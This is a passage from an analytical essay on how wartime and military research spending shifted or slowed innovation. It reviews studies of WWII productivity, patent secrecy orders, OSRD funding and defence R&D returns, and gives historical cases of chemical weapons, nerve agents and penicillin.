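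An example based on one of Field's, with invented numbers, illustrates this. A factory needs 40,000 hours of work for its first B-24 bomber and 20,000 for its last. It then switches to the larger B-29, which takes 100,000 hours at first and 50,000 by the end. The labour needed to build each model has halved, but the factory's overall progress depends on how many B-24s a B-29 is worth.

| Value of one B-29 | Hours per B-24 equivalent at the end | Change in productivity since the last B-24 |
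|---|---|---|
| Two B-24s | 25,000 | Down 20% |
| Three B-24s | About 16,700 | Up 20% |

B-29s cost about three times as much as B-24s on average. They flew further, carried more and had pressurised cabins, but no market existed to put a value on these improvements.

The two accounts are hard to reconcile completely, even for the aircraft industry. By Ilzetzki's figures, hours worked and floor space grew to about 2.5 times their January 1942 level, while the number of aircraft made grew to about 3.5 times, a large gain in efficiency. But he counts aircraft as they left the production line, and Field points out that thousands then went to modification centres, where workers ripped out new equipment and replaced it. Ilzetzki's measure leaves out that extra work. It also leaves out improvements in the aircraft, which may more than offset the omitted work.

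Ilzetzki also found that plants with large wartime output took out more patents in the following decade, but only if they had been working near capacity. This suggests that some of what they learned remained useful after they stopped making the wartime products. Field accepts moderate lasting gains in aircraft manufacture but sees almost none in the rest of manufacturing. Ilzetzki's study covers aircraft plants, so it cannot refute Field's view of other industries.

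### Replies to Field

In 2025 the journal Social Science History published a symposium on Field's book about mobilisation. The contributors mostly accepted that productivity fell but disagreed about what the fall means. According to Field, Peter Meyer of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics raised the possibility that new workers were less skilled than the men they replaced. If so, some of the apparent fall in total factor productivity was a fall in the quality of labour. Field replied that employers in electronics valued women's dexterity, and that experienced men lost much of their advantage when the products changed. The objection matters more for 1945 than for 1948, because most of the wartime increase in women's employment disappeared soon after the war.

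Mitch (2025), in *Comments on Alexander Field*, asks what the actual mobilisation should be compared with, and whether the government had better ways to mobilise. Field compares it with a world at peace, in which manufacturing would have kept improving as quickly as it had in the 1930s. Field's longer series shows that this is a strong assumption.

| Period | Growth of TFP in American manufacturing, per year |
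|---|---|
| 1919–1929 | 5.12% |
| 1929–1941 | 3.05% |
| 1941–1948 | −1.40% |
| 1949–1973 | 1.49% |

If growth had continued at 3.05 per cent a year, total factor productivity in 1948 would have been about 24 per cent above its 1941 level. It actually fell short of that by 27 per cent. But growth had already slowed since the 1920s, when factories did most of their conversion to electric power. If it would have slowed to its postwar rate even without the war, the shortfall was about 18 per cent. Both shortfalls are large, but neither calculation proves that the war caused all of the loss.

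Rockoff suggests that the war may have left Americans more confident that they could solve technical problems and more willing to pay scientists and engineers to try, benefits that production records would not show. Part of his evidence is his father, a rubber chemist, who averaged 0.8 successful patent applications a year from 1934 to 1941, 0.5 from 1942 to 1945, and 1.8 from 1946 to 1960. Rockoff found no sign that the later patents drew on anything his father had learned in the war, but he remembers how proud his father was of his war work. Field finds the idea hard to assess, and adds that the same confidence may have helped lead American governments into the Bay of Pigs invasion and Vietnam.

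According to Field, Mitch also proposed that the war permanently raised American military spending. Field set this aside as a political effect, which is fair in a book about productivity. But a permanent, well-funded buyer of weapons may be one of the war's most important results for the development of dangerous technology.

Gordon remains unconvinced by Field. Nintil compares their estimates of TFP growth across the economy from 1941 to 1948, which are 3.39 per cent a year for Gordon and 2.01 per cent for Field. So productivity rose even on Field's figures. The growth came mainly from shops and wholesalers, railways, and electricity and gas companies, which had to manage with little new equipment during the war. This fits Ilzetzki's idea that necessity makes firms more efficient, but it does not support the argument that they learned to be more efficient by making weapons.

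Manufacturing productivity also seems to have fallen during other wars and military build-ups. A 1946 government study concluded that output per hour in American manufacturing was lower in 1919 than in 1914. The economists Valerie Ramey and Matthew Shapiro, whom Field cites, found that the military build-ups for Korea, Vietnam and the Reagan years reduced manufacturing productivity at first.

### Science and civilian research

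Productivity figures are a poor measure of research that would have paid off years later. In *Science Since Babylon* (1961), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price looked instead at publications, plotting the running total of papers listed since 1900 in Physics Abstracts, a journal that summarises new research. The total grew roughly exponentially, but the flow of new papers dropped during both world wars. After each war, growth returned to about its earlier rate, along a curve parallel to the old one, and Price saw no sign that either war had permanently changed that rate.

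Physics can return to its old growth rate after a war without catching up to its earlier trend. Suppose a field that doubles its yearly output every twelve years comes out of a war producing three quarters of the papers that trend predicted. If it then grows at its old rate, it stays about five years behind the trend. The parallel curves suggest a lasting delay of this kind, though a count of papers cannot show whether the missing ones mattered.

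Some papers were missing only because wartime work was secret, so patents help to show how much research stopped. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) shows that American patenting fell by nearly half by 1943. The paper counts patents by application date and includes most of the applications kept secret during the war, so secrecy orders explain little of the fall. Each broad technical field's share of patents stayed fairly stable, which suggests that the decline affected most kinds of invention.

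Field also cites a study that compared the wording of American patents to identify breakthroughs, meaning patents that differed from earlier ones but resembled later ones. Breakthroughs peaked in the early 1930s and were noticeably scarce during the war. Industrial research had been growing quickly until then, with American companies and laboratories employing 10,918 people in research and development in 1933 and 27,777 in 1940.

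Television is the clearest case of a civilian technology that the war held up. Commercial television debuted in the United States at the New York World's Fair of 1939, and the government banned the production of sets from April 1942 to August 1945. Field says the war delayed large-scale production by at least six years. That estimate is too high if it includes all the time after 1939, because the country was at peace for the first two of those years and the ban lasted only 40 months. Radar also used cathode-ray tubes, which displayed the picture in early televisions, so the factories that made them gained experience that television manufacturers could use later. A net delay of two to four years seems more likely.

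Design work on new car models stopped for a similar time, thirty months, until the autumn of 1944. Car production resumed only in October 1945.

### Secrecy orders

Even inventors who carried on with civilian work could lose the use of what they invented. In July 1940, after the fall of France, Congress allowed the Patent Office to keep an invention secret if publishing it might harm "the public safety or defense". Patent examiners sent any application that seemed relevant to defence to specialists from the armed forces and three civilian war agencies, including OSRD. If any one agency recommended secrecy, the Patent Office stopped examining the application and ordered the inventor to tell nobody about it. The inventor could offer the invention to the government but could not appeal, and from 1941 anyone who disobeyed risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

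The Patent Office issued about 11,200 of these orders during the war, covering roughly one application in 25. In the broad field that included radar, the proportion reached between a quarter and a third. In a few narrow fields, such as cryptography, nuclear reactions and synthetic rubber, it was more than half at the height of the war.

Gross found that companies with a high proportion of secret patent applications in a field were more likely to stop patenting in that field, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small companies and those with no OSRD contract. Gross thinks these companies more likely cut back on research than switched to keeping their inventions as trade secrets. If they had switched, he would have expected large companies to react more.

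He also searched the product catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from wartime patent titles. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

Gross measured the effect on later inventors by comparing inventions that had been secret for different lengths of time. The government lifted nearly all the secrecy orders together in November 1945, so an invention from 1940 could have been secret for five years, but one from early 1945 for only a few months. Among companies without OSRD contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely than those from 1940 to be cited by a later patent, after he allowed for differences between years and fields. The gap appeared mostly in patents filed three or four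 years afterwards, and then faded. Gross calls this a "lost generation" of later inventions. The Patent Office began printing citations only in 1947, so he could not count earlier ones, but he got similar results by tracing how new technical words spread.

He found no such effect on inventions by OSRD's contractors, perhaps because the contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers. The orders also worked as the government wanted, since words from secret patents became more common in books and other patents only from 1945. On this evidence, secrecy delayed civilian uses and outside inventors more than it slowed the war programmes. The British government's silence about Colossus had a similar effect on computing.

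### Patents in the American Civil War

This kind of redirection is much older than government laboratories. *The Impact of War on Resource Allocation*, a study of patenting during the American Civil War (1861–1865), found that the war significantly misallocated inventors' efforts. Moving around the country became harder, and inventors earned less from their work. The prospect of military sales also drew in people whose time would have been especially valuable elsewhere.

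The economy recovered quickly after the war, and the study concludes that the misallocation was temporary and did not limit later progress for long. This is good evidence that a war does not permanently damage a country's ability to invent, but it does not show that inventors later made up for the lost years.

### Where the losses fell

The American government chose what to stop based on the needs of the war, so the war mostly slowed technologies with little military use. The government delayed work on cars, television, housing and roads, while giving the atomic bomb project the highest priority for materials.

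The fall in productivity delayed weapons much less than one might infer from Field's percentages. A government at war will often accept waste to get a weapon sooner. The US government paid for both the atomic bomb project and the B-29 programme, which cost more than $3 billion, about 50% more than the bomb project.

War also slowed some weapons development. Field points out that before the United States entered the war, American designers had finished designing every military aircraft that the country went on to use in large numbers. Piston engines also improved very little after 1940, although factories made hundreds of thousands of them. Mass production discourages design changes, and Ford eventually refused to accept any more of them from the Army. But piston engines stopped improving partly because engineers had moved to jets, so even here the slowdown mainly affected the older technology.

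Basic research that the war prevented is harder to classify, because it would have contributed to both civilian and military technology. In his 1945 report on science policy, Vannevar Bush treated the war's achievements as having used up a reservoir of basic knowledge. If he was right, the war may also have delayed some later weapons by keeping physicists from open research. Nobody has measured that delay, which would have to be several years to offset the time the war saved in developing the atomic bomb.

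Of the ways war slows technology, only secrecy clearly affected dangerous technology, by slowing its spread to other countries and companies. Secrecy also lasted longest for dangerous technology. By the end of 1945 fewer than 800 secrecy orders remained in force, and most covered nuclear energy.

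## Whether military research raises total innovation or shifts it

During the Second World War, Americans applied for far fewer patents than before, yet their government paid for more research than ever. Case studies such as Ruttan's cannot settle whether that research added to total innovation in the long run, because they begin with technologies that succeeded. Economists have therefore compared places, industries and periods with more military research to those with less. The main difficulty is that governments do not hand out research money at random. If they favour fields that were about to advance anyway, the money will look more effective than it was.

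### OSRD's effect on later patents

Gross and Sampat (2020), in *America, Jump-Started*, tested whether OSRD changed American invention after the agency closed. They matched its contracts to 3,137 patented inventions and compared these with the full record of American patents. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight of the country's patents, more than five times the prewar share and nearly twice the share at the peak of the Cold War. The fall in total patenting explains only part of this rise, since halving the total would only have doubled the government's share.

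They mainly compared clusters, each consisting of one technical field in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts. They calculated the share of each cluster's patents between 1941 and 1948 that OSRD had funded, and tracked the clusters' patenting from 1930 to 1970. Before the war, clusters that later got a lot of OSRD money grew no faster than the rest. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than those with no OSRD money. Most of this effect came from electrical and electronic technology.

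The lasting growth came after the war. In Middlesex County, where the Rad Lab was, communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war and then fell back almost to their old level, but by 1965 they were more than ten times the prewar figure. Gross and Sampat found that neither later patents citing OSRD's inventions nor patents by OSRD's own contractors accounted for this second rise. Cold War research money did not explain it either, because clusters grew by similar amounts whether they received much of it or little.

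They attribute the growth to agglomeration, the advantage companies in the same field gain from being near one another. Such companies can hire from the same pool of specialists and learn from each other's work. Once war research had gathered enough specialists in one place, other companies moved in and new ones started up. But this happened only in counties that were already in the top 5 per cent for patents in the 1930s, so the money strengthened existing centres of invention rather than creating new ones.

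The objection that OSRD funded places that would have prospered anyway applies here too. Gross and Sampat reply that OSRD chose projects for their use in the current war, not their long-term promise. It put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets because it saw rockets as weapons for a future war. The similar growth before 1940 supports their reply, since it makes it unlikely that all the funded clusters were already pulling ahead. Microwave electronics could still have been about to take off in Massachusetts without the funding.

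### Why the change of direction is clearer than the total

Some of the growth in heavily funded clusters probably came at the expense of others. Invention declined after the war in clusters that had received little OSRD money, and Gross and Sampat think some of it may have moved to the heavily funded ones. They note that they measured a widening gap between clusters, not the effect of the money on each cluster separately. In 1980, electrical industries employed roughly 90 per cent more people in counties that had done related OSRD research than in other counties, but Gross and Sampat caution that some of those jobs may have come from elsewhere in the country.

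Comparing American patents with British and French ones, field by field, provides evidence beyond individual counties. In the quarter of fields with the most OSRD funding, American patenting had grown over 50 per cent more than foreign patenting by 1970. This is strong evidence against OSRD having merely picked fields that were becoming promising everywhere, because foreign patenting should then have grown similarly.

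However, the comparison measures how much more patenting grew in funded fields than in other fields in the United States, minus the same difference abroad. It leaves out anything that raised or lowered all American patenting equally, so it cannot show the effect on total patenting. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that foreign patenting does not change.

| Invented case | Patents in funded fields | Patents in other fields | Total |
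|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| New research adds to the old | 150 | 900 | 1,050 |
| Research moves between fields | 140 | 840 | 980 |

In both of the later cases, patenting in funded fields has risen by 50 per cent relative to the other fields. The statistical result would therefore be the same, even though total patenting rises by 5 per cent in one case and falls by 2 per cent in the other.

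Gross and Sampat also compared American and foreign inventors who applied for patents in the United States. They found signs that Americans had lost a little ground in fields with low OSRD funding, as we would expect if some research had shifted out of those fields. In the 2023 version of their study, they conclude that the war permanently changed the direction of American innovation. Their evidence supports this well, but the war hurt Britain and France far more than the United States. If it hurt British and French electronics more than other industries in those countries, the comparison exaggerates what OSRD achieved.

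A lasting change in the direction of research matters for safety even if total innovation never rose. In the 1940s, OSRD funded a larger share of patents in nuclear energy than in any other field, and its share was also high in radar, semiconductors, computing and cryptography. All of these fields are dual-use. US involvement in the war lasted less than four years, but it was still drawing inventors towards some of them 25 years later.

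### How companies respond to defence research

Military research could raise total innovation if it led companies to do more research of their own. *The Intellectual Spoils of War* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) tests this with data on industries in rich countries and on individual French firms. Governments may fund research in an industry because it is already doing well, which would make it hard to separate cause from effect. The paper therefore uses predicted changes in defence research, which depend more on military and political decisions than on any one industry's prospects.

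Moretti and colleagues found that when government-funded research in an industry rose by 10 per cent, privately funded research in that industry rose by 5 to 6 per cent. Private research in the same industry also increased in other countries. The extra private research that resulted from defence funding then raised productivity.

How much private money extra public funding brings in depends on how research spending was already split between government and companies. In an industry where the government spends $20 million and companies spend $80 million, an extra $2 million of public money would bring in $4 million to $5 million of private money. If each spent $50 million, an extra $5 million from the government would bring in only $2.5 million to $3 million.

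This is good evidence against the simple view that defence research crowds out private research in the same industry, but weaker evidence about research as a whole. Experienced scientists are scarce, so some of the extra spending may have gone on higher salaries for the same people. And if an aircraft company hires engineers away from a maker of farm machinery, a study of the aircraft industry will record the gain but not the loss.

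The effect on other countries is also a reason for concern, because it suggests that a government funding defence research can speed up work in the same industries abroad, even without spies or captured engineers.

### American research budgets since 1947

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, measured effects on the whole American economy, so their estimates include losses as well as gains. They collected congressional appropriations since 1947 for research at five federal agencies, including the Defense Department, NASA and the National Institutes of Health. They read budget documents, committee reports and newspapers to find out why each large change happened. They excluded 46 of the 257 changes because those responded to short-term economic conditions, as the stimulus spending of 2009 did. Most of the others had longer-term aims, and the reasons for defence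 increases included the supposed missile gap.

After an increase in civilian research large enough to add 1 per cent to the government's stock of research, business productivity barely changed for several years, but it was about 0.2 per cent higher by the fifteenth year. Valuable patents and new doctorates in science and engineering also increased. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that civilian government research accounts for at least a fifth of the growth in business productivity since the Second World War, with an average annual return of 140 to 210 per cent.

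Defence research seemed to raise productivity for a few years but not permanently. Clancy notes in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that even a simple correlation links productivity more strongly to civilian research than to defence research, though the civilian link appears later. Fieldhouse and Mertens suggest two reasons. Secrecy keeps other companies from using the results, and defence money goes mainly to development, which took up to 66 cents of each extra dollar. Increases in civilian funding put more into basic research, which others can build on more easily.

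The estimates are too uncertain to show that defence research is worthless to the civilian economy. When Fieldhouse and Mertens considered the two kinds of research together, they found that a 1 per cent increase in the government's stock of research directly raised productivity by about 0.10 per cent if the increase was all civilian. For defence research, the estimate was about zero, with a range of uncertainty from a fall of 0.22 per cent to a rise of 0.39 per cent. Defence research could therefore reduce productivity, or raise it several times as much as civilian research does. Its effects may also take more than 15 years to appear.

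Business productivity also does not capture most of what defence research is meant to achieve. A missile that flies further does not make a factory more efficient. Even if the true effect on productivity were zero, weapons could still have been improving very quickly.

Most of the research cuts that American governments made to reduce deficits in recent decades fell on defence. In *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025) warn, based on their results, that cutting civilian research instead could do more harm to growth.

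### The space race

NASA blurs the line between civilian and defence research, because it counts as civilian although the United States created it in response to Sputnik. Its budget made up the largest part of the increases in civilian research funding that Fieldhouse and Mertens studied. When they left NASA out, the estimated gain in productivity was about the same size but much less certain. Some of their best evidence for civilian research therefore comes from a programme that Congress funded largely because of a military rival.

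Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley's *Moonshot* compares American counties during and after the space race. According to Gross and Sampat, the study found that manufacturing employment, output and productivity grew faster in counties where space research took place. As with the wartime clusters, a county can grow by attracting workers and companies from other counties, so the local gains can't be added up to get the national gain. But the finding fits the view that rivalry helps the civilian economy more when the research is mostly open than when it is secret.

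### Military spending over a longer period

Antolin-Diaz and Surico (2025), in *The Long-Run Effects of Government Spending*, used American data from 1890 to 2015, a period that includes both world wars. They tracked the economy for 15 years after news that changed how much people expected the government to spend on the armed forces. Because the large wars took place abroad, their timing had little to do with the state of the American economy, which makes it easier to separate cause from effect.

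Productivity and innovation fell in the first years after a military build-up and then rose. Between about one and five years after news of the build-up, each extra dollar of government spending had added less than a dollar to GDP, but after 15 years it had added between $1.70 and $2. This pattern is consistent with Field's account of the 1940s, because his main comparison ends in 1948, before most of the later gains would have appeared.

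Antolin-Diaz and Surico think research explains the later gains. Military build-ups raised many kinds of public spending at first, but only public research spending was still clearly higher ten years later. They also found even larger and longer-lasting effects on output and productivity from increases in public research that had little to do with war. On this evidence, military spending helps long-run growth because some of it pays for research, and a government willing to pay for that research could get the same benefit without a war.

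These results depend on very few events. The long-run effect remains when the analysis excludes any one or two of the First World War, the Second World War and the Korean War, but it becomes small and statistically insignificant when all three are excluded. The data also contain only about eight separate 15-year periods, and each large war brought other changes, such as higher taxes and a bigger federal government, whose effects are hard to separate from those of research.

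For still earlier periods, patents are a poor measure of innovation because patent laws differed between countries and many inventors never applied. *Military Spending and Innovation* (Danzer, Danzer and Feuerbaum, 2023) instead uses exhibits at nineteenth-century world fairs, which could include unpatented inventions. Exhibits are also biased, since a government might withhold its best gun or send an impressive one to intimidate its neighbours. Armies at that time also bought far more equipment than research, so this approach is better suited to studying procurement than research programmes like OSRD.

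### Why the results differ

The clearest disagreement is between Antolin-Diaz and Surico, who find that military spending raises productivity in the long run, and Fieldhouse and Mertens, who find no lasting gain from defence research. This is partly because they cover different periods. Antolin-Diaz and Surico's result depends on including at least one of three large wars in the data. Fieldhouse and Mertens's data begin in 1948, so the Korean War is the only one of the three they include.

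Fieldhouse and Mertens also adjust for earlier military news, using the same kind of record that Antolin-Diaz and Surico use for their estimate. This helps isolate the effect of research budgets, but it may remove part of the effect of a war. The adjustment cannot fully explain why they found no significant effect of defence research on productivity, because they found none without it either.

The studies of private research differ mainly in timing. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that for each dollar added to the stock of defence research, the stock of private research rose by as much as 85 cents after about five years. This rise is consistent with Moretti and colleagues' findings. But the stock of private research later fell to as much as 88 cents below the level it would otherwise have reached, a decline that a study covering only the first few years would miss.

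The studies also differ in how they treat research that moves from one place or field to another.

| Study | What it compares | Effect on the estimate if favoured fields draw researchers from others |
|---|---|---|
| Gross and Sampat | American counties and technical fields | Makes the gain look larger |
| Moretti and colleagues | Industries in rich countries, and French firms | Can make the gain look larger |
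| Fieldhouse and Mertens | The American economy over time, from 1948 | Counts the loss |
| Antolin-Diaz and Surico | The American economy over time, from 1890 | Counts the loss |

The evidence that military research changes the direction of innovation is much firmer than the evidence that it raises the total. Economists can measure differences between counties and industries fairly precisely because they have hundreds to compare, but they have only one American economy to study, and it has been through few large wars. The total may well rise when a build-up includes a lot of research, but the national studies disagree on whether it does.

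### Green patents

If military spending redirects research, some civilian field should lose it. *The Green Peace Dividend* (Markó, 2025) looks at patents for technologies that limit climate change or help people adapt to it. Using data from 1978 to 2016, it estimates what happened to these patents after an unexpected rise in military spending equal to 1 per cent of GDP.

| Countries | Green patents | All patents |
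|---|---|---|
| 18 countries with many green patents | Down 10% | Up more than 20% |
| NATO members with many patents | Down 25% | Down 17% |

Green patents declined in both groups. In the 18 countries, this looks like redirection, because total patents rose sharply. In the NATO members, it looks more like a general loss, because total patents also fell sharply. This difference is worrying because several countries belong to both groups.

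The estimates are also very imprecise. Markó shows 68 per cent error bands, which are already wide, and the 95 per cent bands that economists more often use would be about twice as wide. Green patents in the 18 countries also fell in the same year that military spending rose. Research usually takes longer than that to produce a patent, so the fall may reflect delayed applications or tighter company budgets more than scientists changing fields. Markó accepts that the question needs more research. The result suggests that displacement in green technology is worth investigating, but it is not yet a reliable measure of it.

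### A model in which military spending helps and then harms

Chakraborty (2026), in *The Economics of War*, puts the benefits and costs of military spending into one simple model. Let m be the military share of a country's output. Productivity, which here means output per unit of capital, is

A(m) = A₀(1 + φm − χm²)

A₀ is productivity with no military spending. The number φ measures how much military spending helps at first, through research and practical experience. The number χ measures how quickly the harm grows as secrecy spreads and talented people leave civilian research. Because the harm grows with the square of military spending, m, it is tiny when spending is low but outweighs the benefit when spending is high enough.

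Productivity is highest where a small increase in m no longer changes it. The slope of the curve is A₀(φ − 2χm), which is zero when

m = φ/(2χ)

Chakraborty uses φ = 5 and χ = 60, so productivity peaks when military spending is 5/120 of output, or about 4.2 per cent. At that point productivity is about 10 per cent higher than with no military spending.

Economic growth peaks at a lower share, because military spending also uses up output that the country could have invested. In the model, the growth rate is

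g(m) = s(1 − m)A(m) − δ

where s is the share of civilian income that people invest and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. At the productivity peak, slightly more military spending leaves productivity almost unchanged but still reduces the output available for investment, so growth is already falling. Growth is highest where the gain in productivity exactly offsets the lost investment:

(1 − m)(φ − 2χm) = 1 + φm − χm²

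With Chakraborty's numbers, this happens at a military share of about 3.2 per cent.

| Military share of output | Productivity compared with no military spending | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Same | 1.0% |
| 3.2% | 9.9% higher | 1.38% |
| 4.2% | 10.4% higher | 1.35% |
| 8% | 1.6% higher | 0.6% |

The peak is quite flat, so a country that spent 4.2 per cent instead of 3.2 per cent would grow at almost the same rate.

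These figures illustrate how the model works and are not estimates of how much any country should spend. Chakraborty chose φ and χ to give the growth curve a plausible hump rather than estimating them from data. The productivity formula produces a hump whenever both numbers are positive, so the hump is an assumption and not a finding. Growth peaks at a positive level of military spending only if φ is greater than 1. With φ = 0.9, productivity would still rise at first as spending increased, but any military spending would reduce growth.

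The best share also depends heavily on the inputs. In a second exercise, Chakraborty uses φ = 6 and χ = 50 for the United States, and φ = 4 and χ = 70 for Iran. Growth would then peak at a military share of about 4.8 per cent in the United States and 2.1 per cent in Iran. Changing the savings rate, s, would not move the best share, although Chakraborty suggests that a higher rate could. In the formula, s multiplies the whole of (1 − m)A(m), so it changes the height of the peak but not the military share at which it occurs.

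The model also treats all military spending alike, although spending on soldiers' pensions and spending on microwave research have very different effects on technology. It has only one measure of productivity, so it cannot represent a shift of research from one field to another.

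## How faster weapons research changes the risk of catastrophe

Redirection alone can make the world more dangerous. In the earlier example of a country that moved half of its research effort into military work, a 20-year weapons project took 8.2 years and a 20-year civilian project took 30. If the civilian project was developing a safeguard, such as a treatment for the weapon's victims or a way to detect secret tests, the country would have the weapon almost 22 years before the safeguard, whereas in peacetime the two would have arrived together.

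The harm depends on what determines when safeguards arrive. In the next example, also invented, a weapon creates a 1 per cent annual chance of catastrophe until a safeguard exists and a 0.1 per cent annual chance afterwards.

| Invented case | Weapon arrives | Safeguard arrives | Chance of catastrophe within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | Year 20 | Year 30 | 11% |
| Earlier weapon, safeguard on its old date | Year 10 | Year 30 | 20% |
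| Earlier weapon, safeguard still ten years behind | Year 10 | Year 20 | 12% |
| Earlier weapon, safeguard only five years behind | Year 10 | Year 15 | 8% |

Developing a weapon earlier nearly doubles the risk of catastrophe if safeguards come from slow civilian science that the weapon doesn't influence. It makes little difference if people start work on safeguards only once a weapon frightens them. A war that also speeds up work on safeguards could even reduce the risk. Anyone who thinks faster weapons research is dangerous therefore needs a reason to expect safeguards to fall behind.

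### Why safeguards can fall behind

International rules on nuclear weapons came long after the first atomic bomb. According to *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022), the bomb's power immediately prompted the Baruch Plan, a failed attempt at international control through the United Nations. Governments agreed to ban most nuclear tests in 1963, 18 years after the first explosion, and signed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968. They were unlikely to negotiate over a weapon that nobody had built, so if the bomb had been developed later, the treaties would probably have come later too. But the rivalry that sped up weapons development also delayed the treaties, because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union trusted the other to comply.

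Secrecy keeps outsiders from noticing mistakes. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but went on developing such weapons for decades, and 80,000 Hours notes that accidental releases from its research facilities killed dozens of people. After an anthrax leak in 1979, officials blamed contaminated meat. Information can also fail to reach decision-makers within a government. Jürgen Renn's *Introduction* (2017) to a history of chemical warfare describes how the United States sprayed forests and crops in Vietnam with herbicides. It soon became clear that this did little to the enemy's supplies, but the spraying stopped only after the evidence reached President Nixon. Secrecy also slows a weapon's spread, however, so more openness would not always be safer.

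Fear of a rival also makes leaders accept risks they would otherwise refuse. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, summarised this reasoning as "If they might be doing X, we must do X" (quoted by Stephen Clare, writing as poppinfresh). In 1942 physicists on the bomb project calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, but a small group made that judgement in secret, in wartime, about a risk to everyone on Earth. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre raises the related worry that armed forces may tolerate unreliable AI systems because they are relatively accepting of accidents.

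Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe use game theory to study such decisions in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In their model, two states compete over a technology that could harm both, and each can use the technology immediately or wait until it has learned to make it safer. If the two are moderately hostile, the state that is behind holds back unless it catches up. If they are bitter enemies and the gap is small, the state that is behind sacrifices safety for a chance to win. Safety research can also backfire in the model, because a state that thinks the technology is safer may use a more powerful and riskier version. These results depend on assumptions about what states want, so they need testing against history.

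### Chlorine at Ypres

Chemical weapons are a useful test because one kind was developed during the First World War and another through peacetime research. On 22 April 1915, German troops released 150 tons of chlorine gas at Ypres in Belgium. *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* (Schmaltz, Wolf and colleagues, 2017) puts the toll at at least 1,000 dead and 4,000 injured.

The underlying science all predated the war. Chemists had known about chlorine since the eighteenth century, and the German dye industry already made it in bulk. Renn points out that Germany had no secret gas factories in the First World War because its ordinary chemical companies could supply what the Army needed. In September 1914 officers suggested using by-products of explosives manufacture as weapons, and seven months later they were ready to attack with chlorine. The deadlock in the trenches gave them a reason to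 try it.

After Ypres, the war sped up research. Fritz Haber, the chemist who directed the attack, had earlier found the way to make ammonia on which the world's fertiliser supply still depends. By September 1917, his Berlin institute employed some 2,000 people and had a budget 50 times its peacetime level, according to his biographer Margit Szöllösi-Janze. New agents followed, including mustard gas in 1917, which greatly increased casualties, but gas did not decide the war.

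The Hague conventions already restricted poison and gas in war before this weapon existed, and lawyers had foreseen gas attacks. But the wording left loopholes. Defenders of the attack later argued that the rules covered shells from movable guns and not gas from fixed cylinders, or that military necessity excused a breach. Even a rule made before a weapon exists can fail if governments at war have a strong enough reason to evade it.

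The British response to the gas attack supports both sides of the argument about speed. Less than 24 hours after the attack, the British commander Sir John French telegraphed London to demand similar weapons for his troops and ask for protection against gas. In Haber's institute, six of the nine departments worked on attack and three on defence. Gas masks improved quickly, but mustard gas also burned the skin, so a mask was no longer enough.

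The research continued after Germany's defeat. Haber expected the victors to forbid it, so he moved his institute's pharmacological department into a civilian institute for agriculture and forestry, where the work could pass as pest control. Szöllösi-Janze found that the German armed forces secretly paid its running costs. Scientists in this network developed the pesticide Zyklon B, which the Nazis later used to murder people in the extermination camps.

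Any industrial country could have made chlorine into a weapon without the First World War, but it would have had little reason to until its next long war. The 1915 attack probably changed armies' willingness to use gas more than it changed chemists' ability to produce it.

### Nerve agents and the fear of retaliation

Fighting contributed even less to the discovery of nerve agents. Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, was looking for insecticides when he found tabun in 1936 and sarin two years later. Preparation for war then played a part, because the Nazi government required inventors to report anything of military value, and the Army soon learned of the discovery. If Germany had not been rearming, tabun might have remained a pesticide too dangerous to sell.

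In the early 1950s, chemists at the British company ICI, who like Schrader were looking for pesticides, found compounds that led to another family of nerve agents. Civilian chemists would therefore probably have found such poisons within about fifteen years of Schrader's discovery, whatever Germany did.

War and rearmament had a much clearer effect on production. According to Renn, the German Army's weapons office set up a company with a misleading name in 1935. The company built more than 114 factories, many hidden in forests, and these made tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas, tabun and other poisons. Large-scale production of tabun began in 1942.

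Germany never used its nerve agents in battle, and the usual explanation is fear of retaliation. An IG Farben director reportedly told Hitler that the Allies could probably make them too. The Allies could not, so a false belief about a rival may have prevented an attack. Japan's behaviour is stronger evidence that fear of retaliation deterred chemical attacks. Its forces used chemical weapons more than 2,000 times between 1937 and 1945, mainly against China, which could not retaliate with chemical weapons, but held back against the Americans, who could.

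More weapons therefore did not simply lead to more use, but deterrence protected only those who could retaliate. Stockpiles and the knowledge of how to make the weapons also outlasted the war. Iraqi forces used nerve agents against Kurdish civilians in the 1980s, with expertise and equipment from German companies. In 2013, a sarin attack in Syria killed an estimated 600 to 1,300 people, 75 years after Schrader's team discovered the agent. At Ammendorf in eastern Germany, where a factory had made over 25,000 tons of mustard gas, the authorities demolished the buildings and covered the site with three metres of earth.

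Bans on chemical weapons came very slowly, and most of the delay was political. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned their use, and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention banned their possession, 78 years after the gas attack at Ypres. Inspectors later removed Syria's declared stocks, even during its civil war.

### Penicillin and other protection

War can also speed up the development of technologies that save lives. In *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*, Gross and Sampat (2025) studied the Committee on Medical Research, the branch of OSRD that paid for wartime medicine. The committee signed about 570 contracts between 1941 and 1945 at a cost of about $21 million, roughly a hundredth of the cost of the atomic bomb.

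Penicillin was the committee's most famous success. Alexander Fleming had discovered it in 1928, but at the start of the war nobody could make enough to treat a single patient. By 1944 American companies were meeting the armed forces' needs, and by 1945 they could supply civilians as well. The committee persuaded companies to take part, passed information between them and paid for clinical trials, and another war agency helped about 20 producers to expand. Officials at first expected more from synthetic penicillin and spent heavily on trying to make it, but that effort failed.

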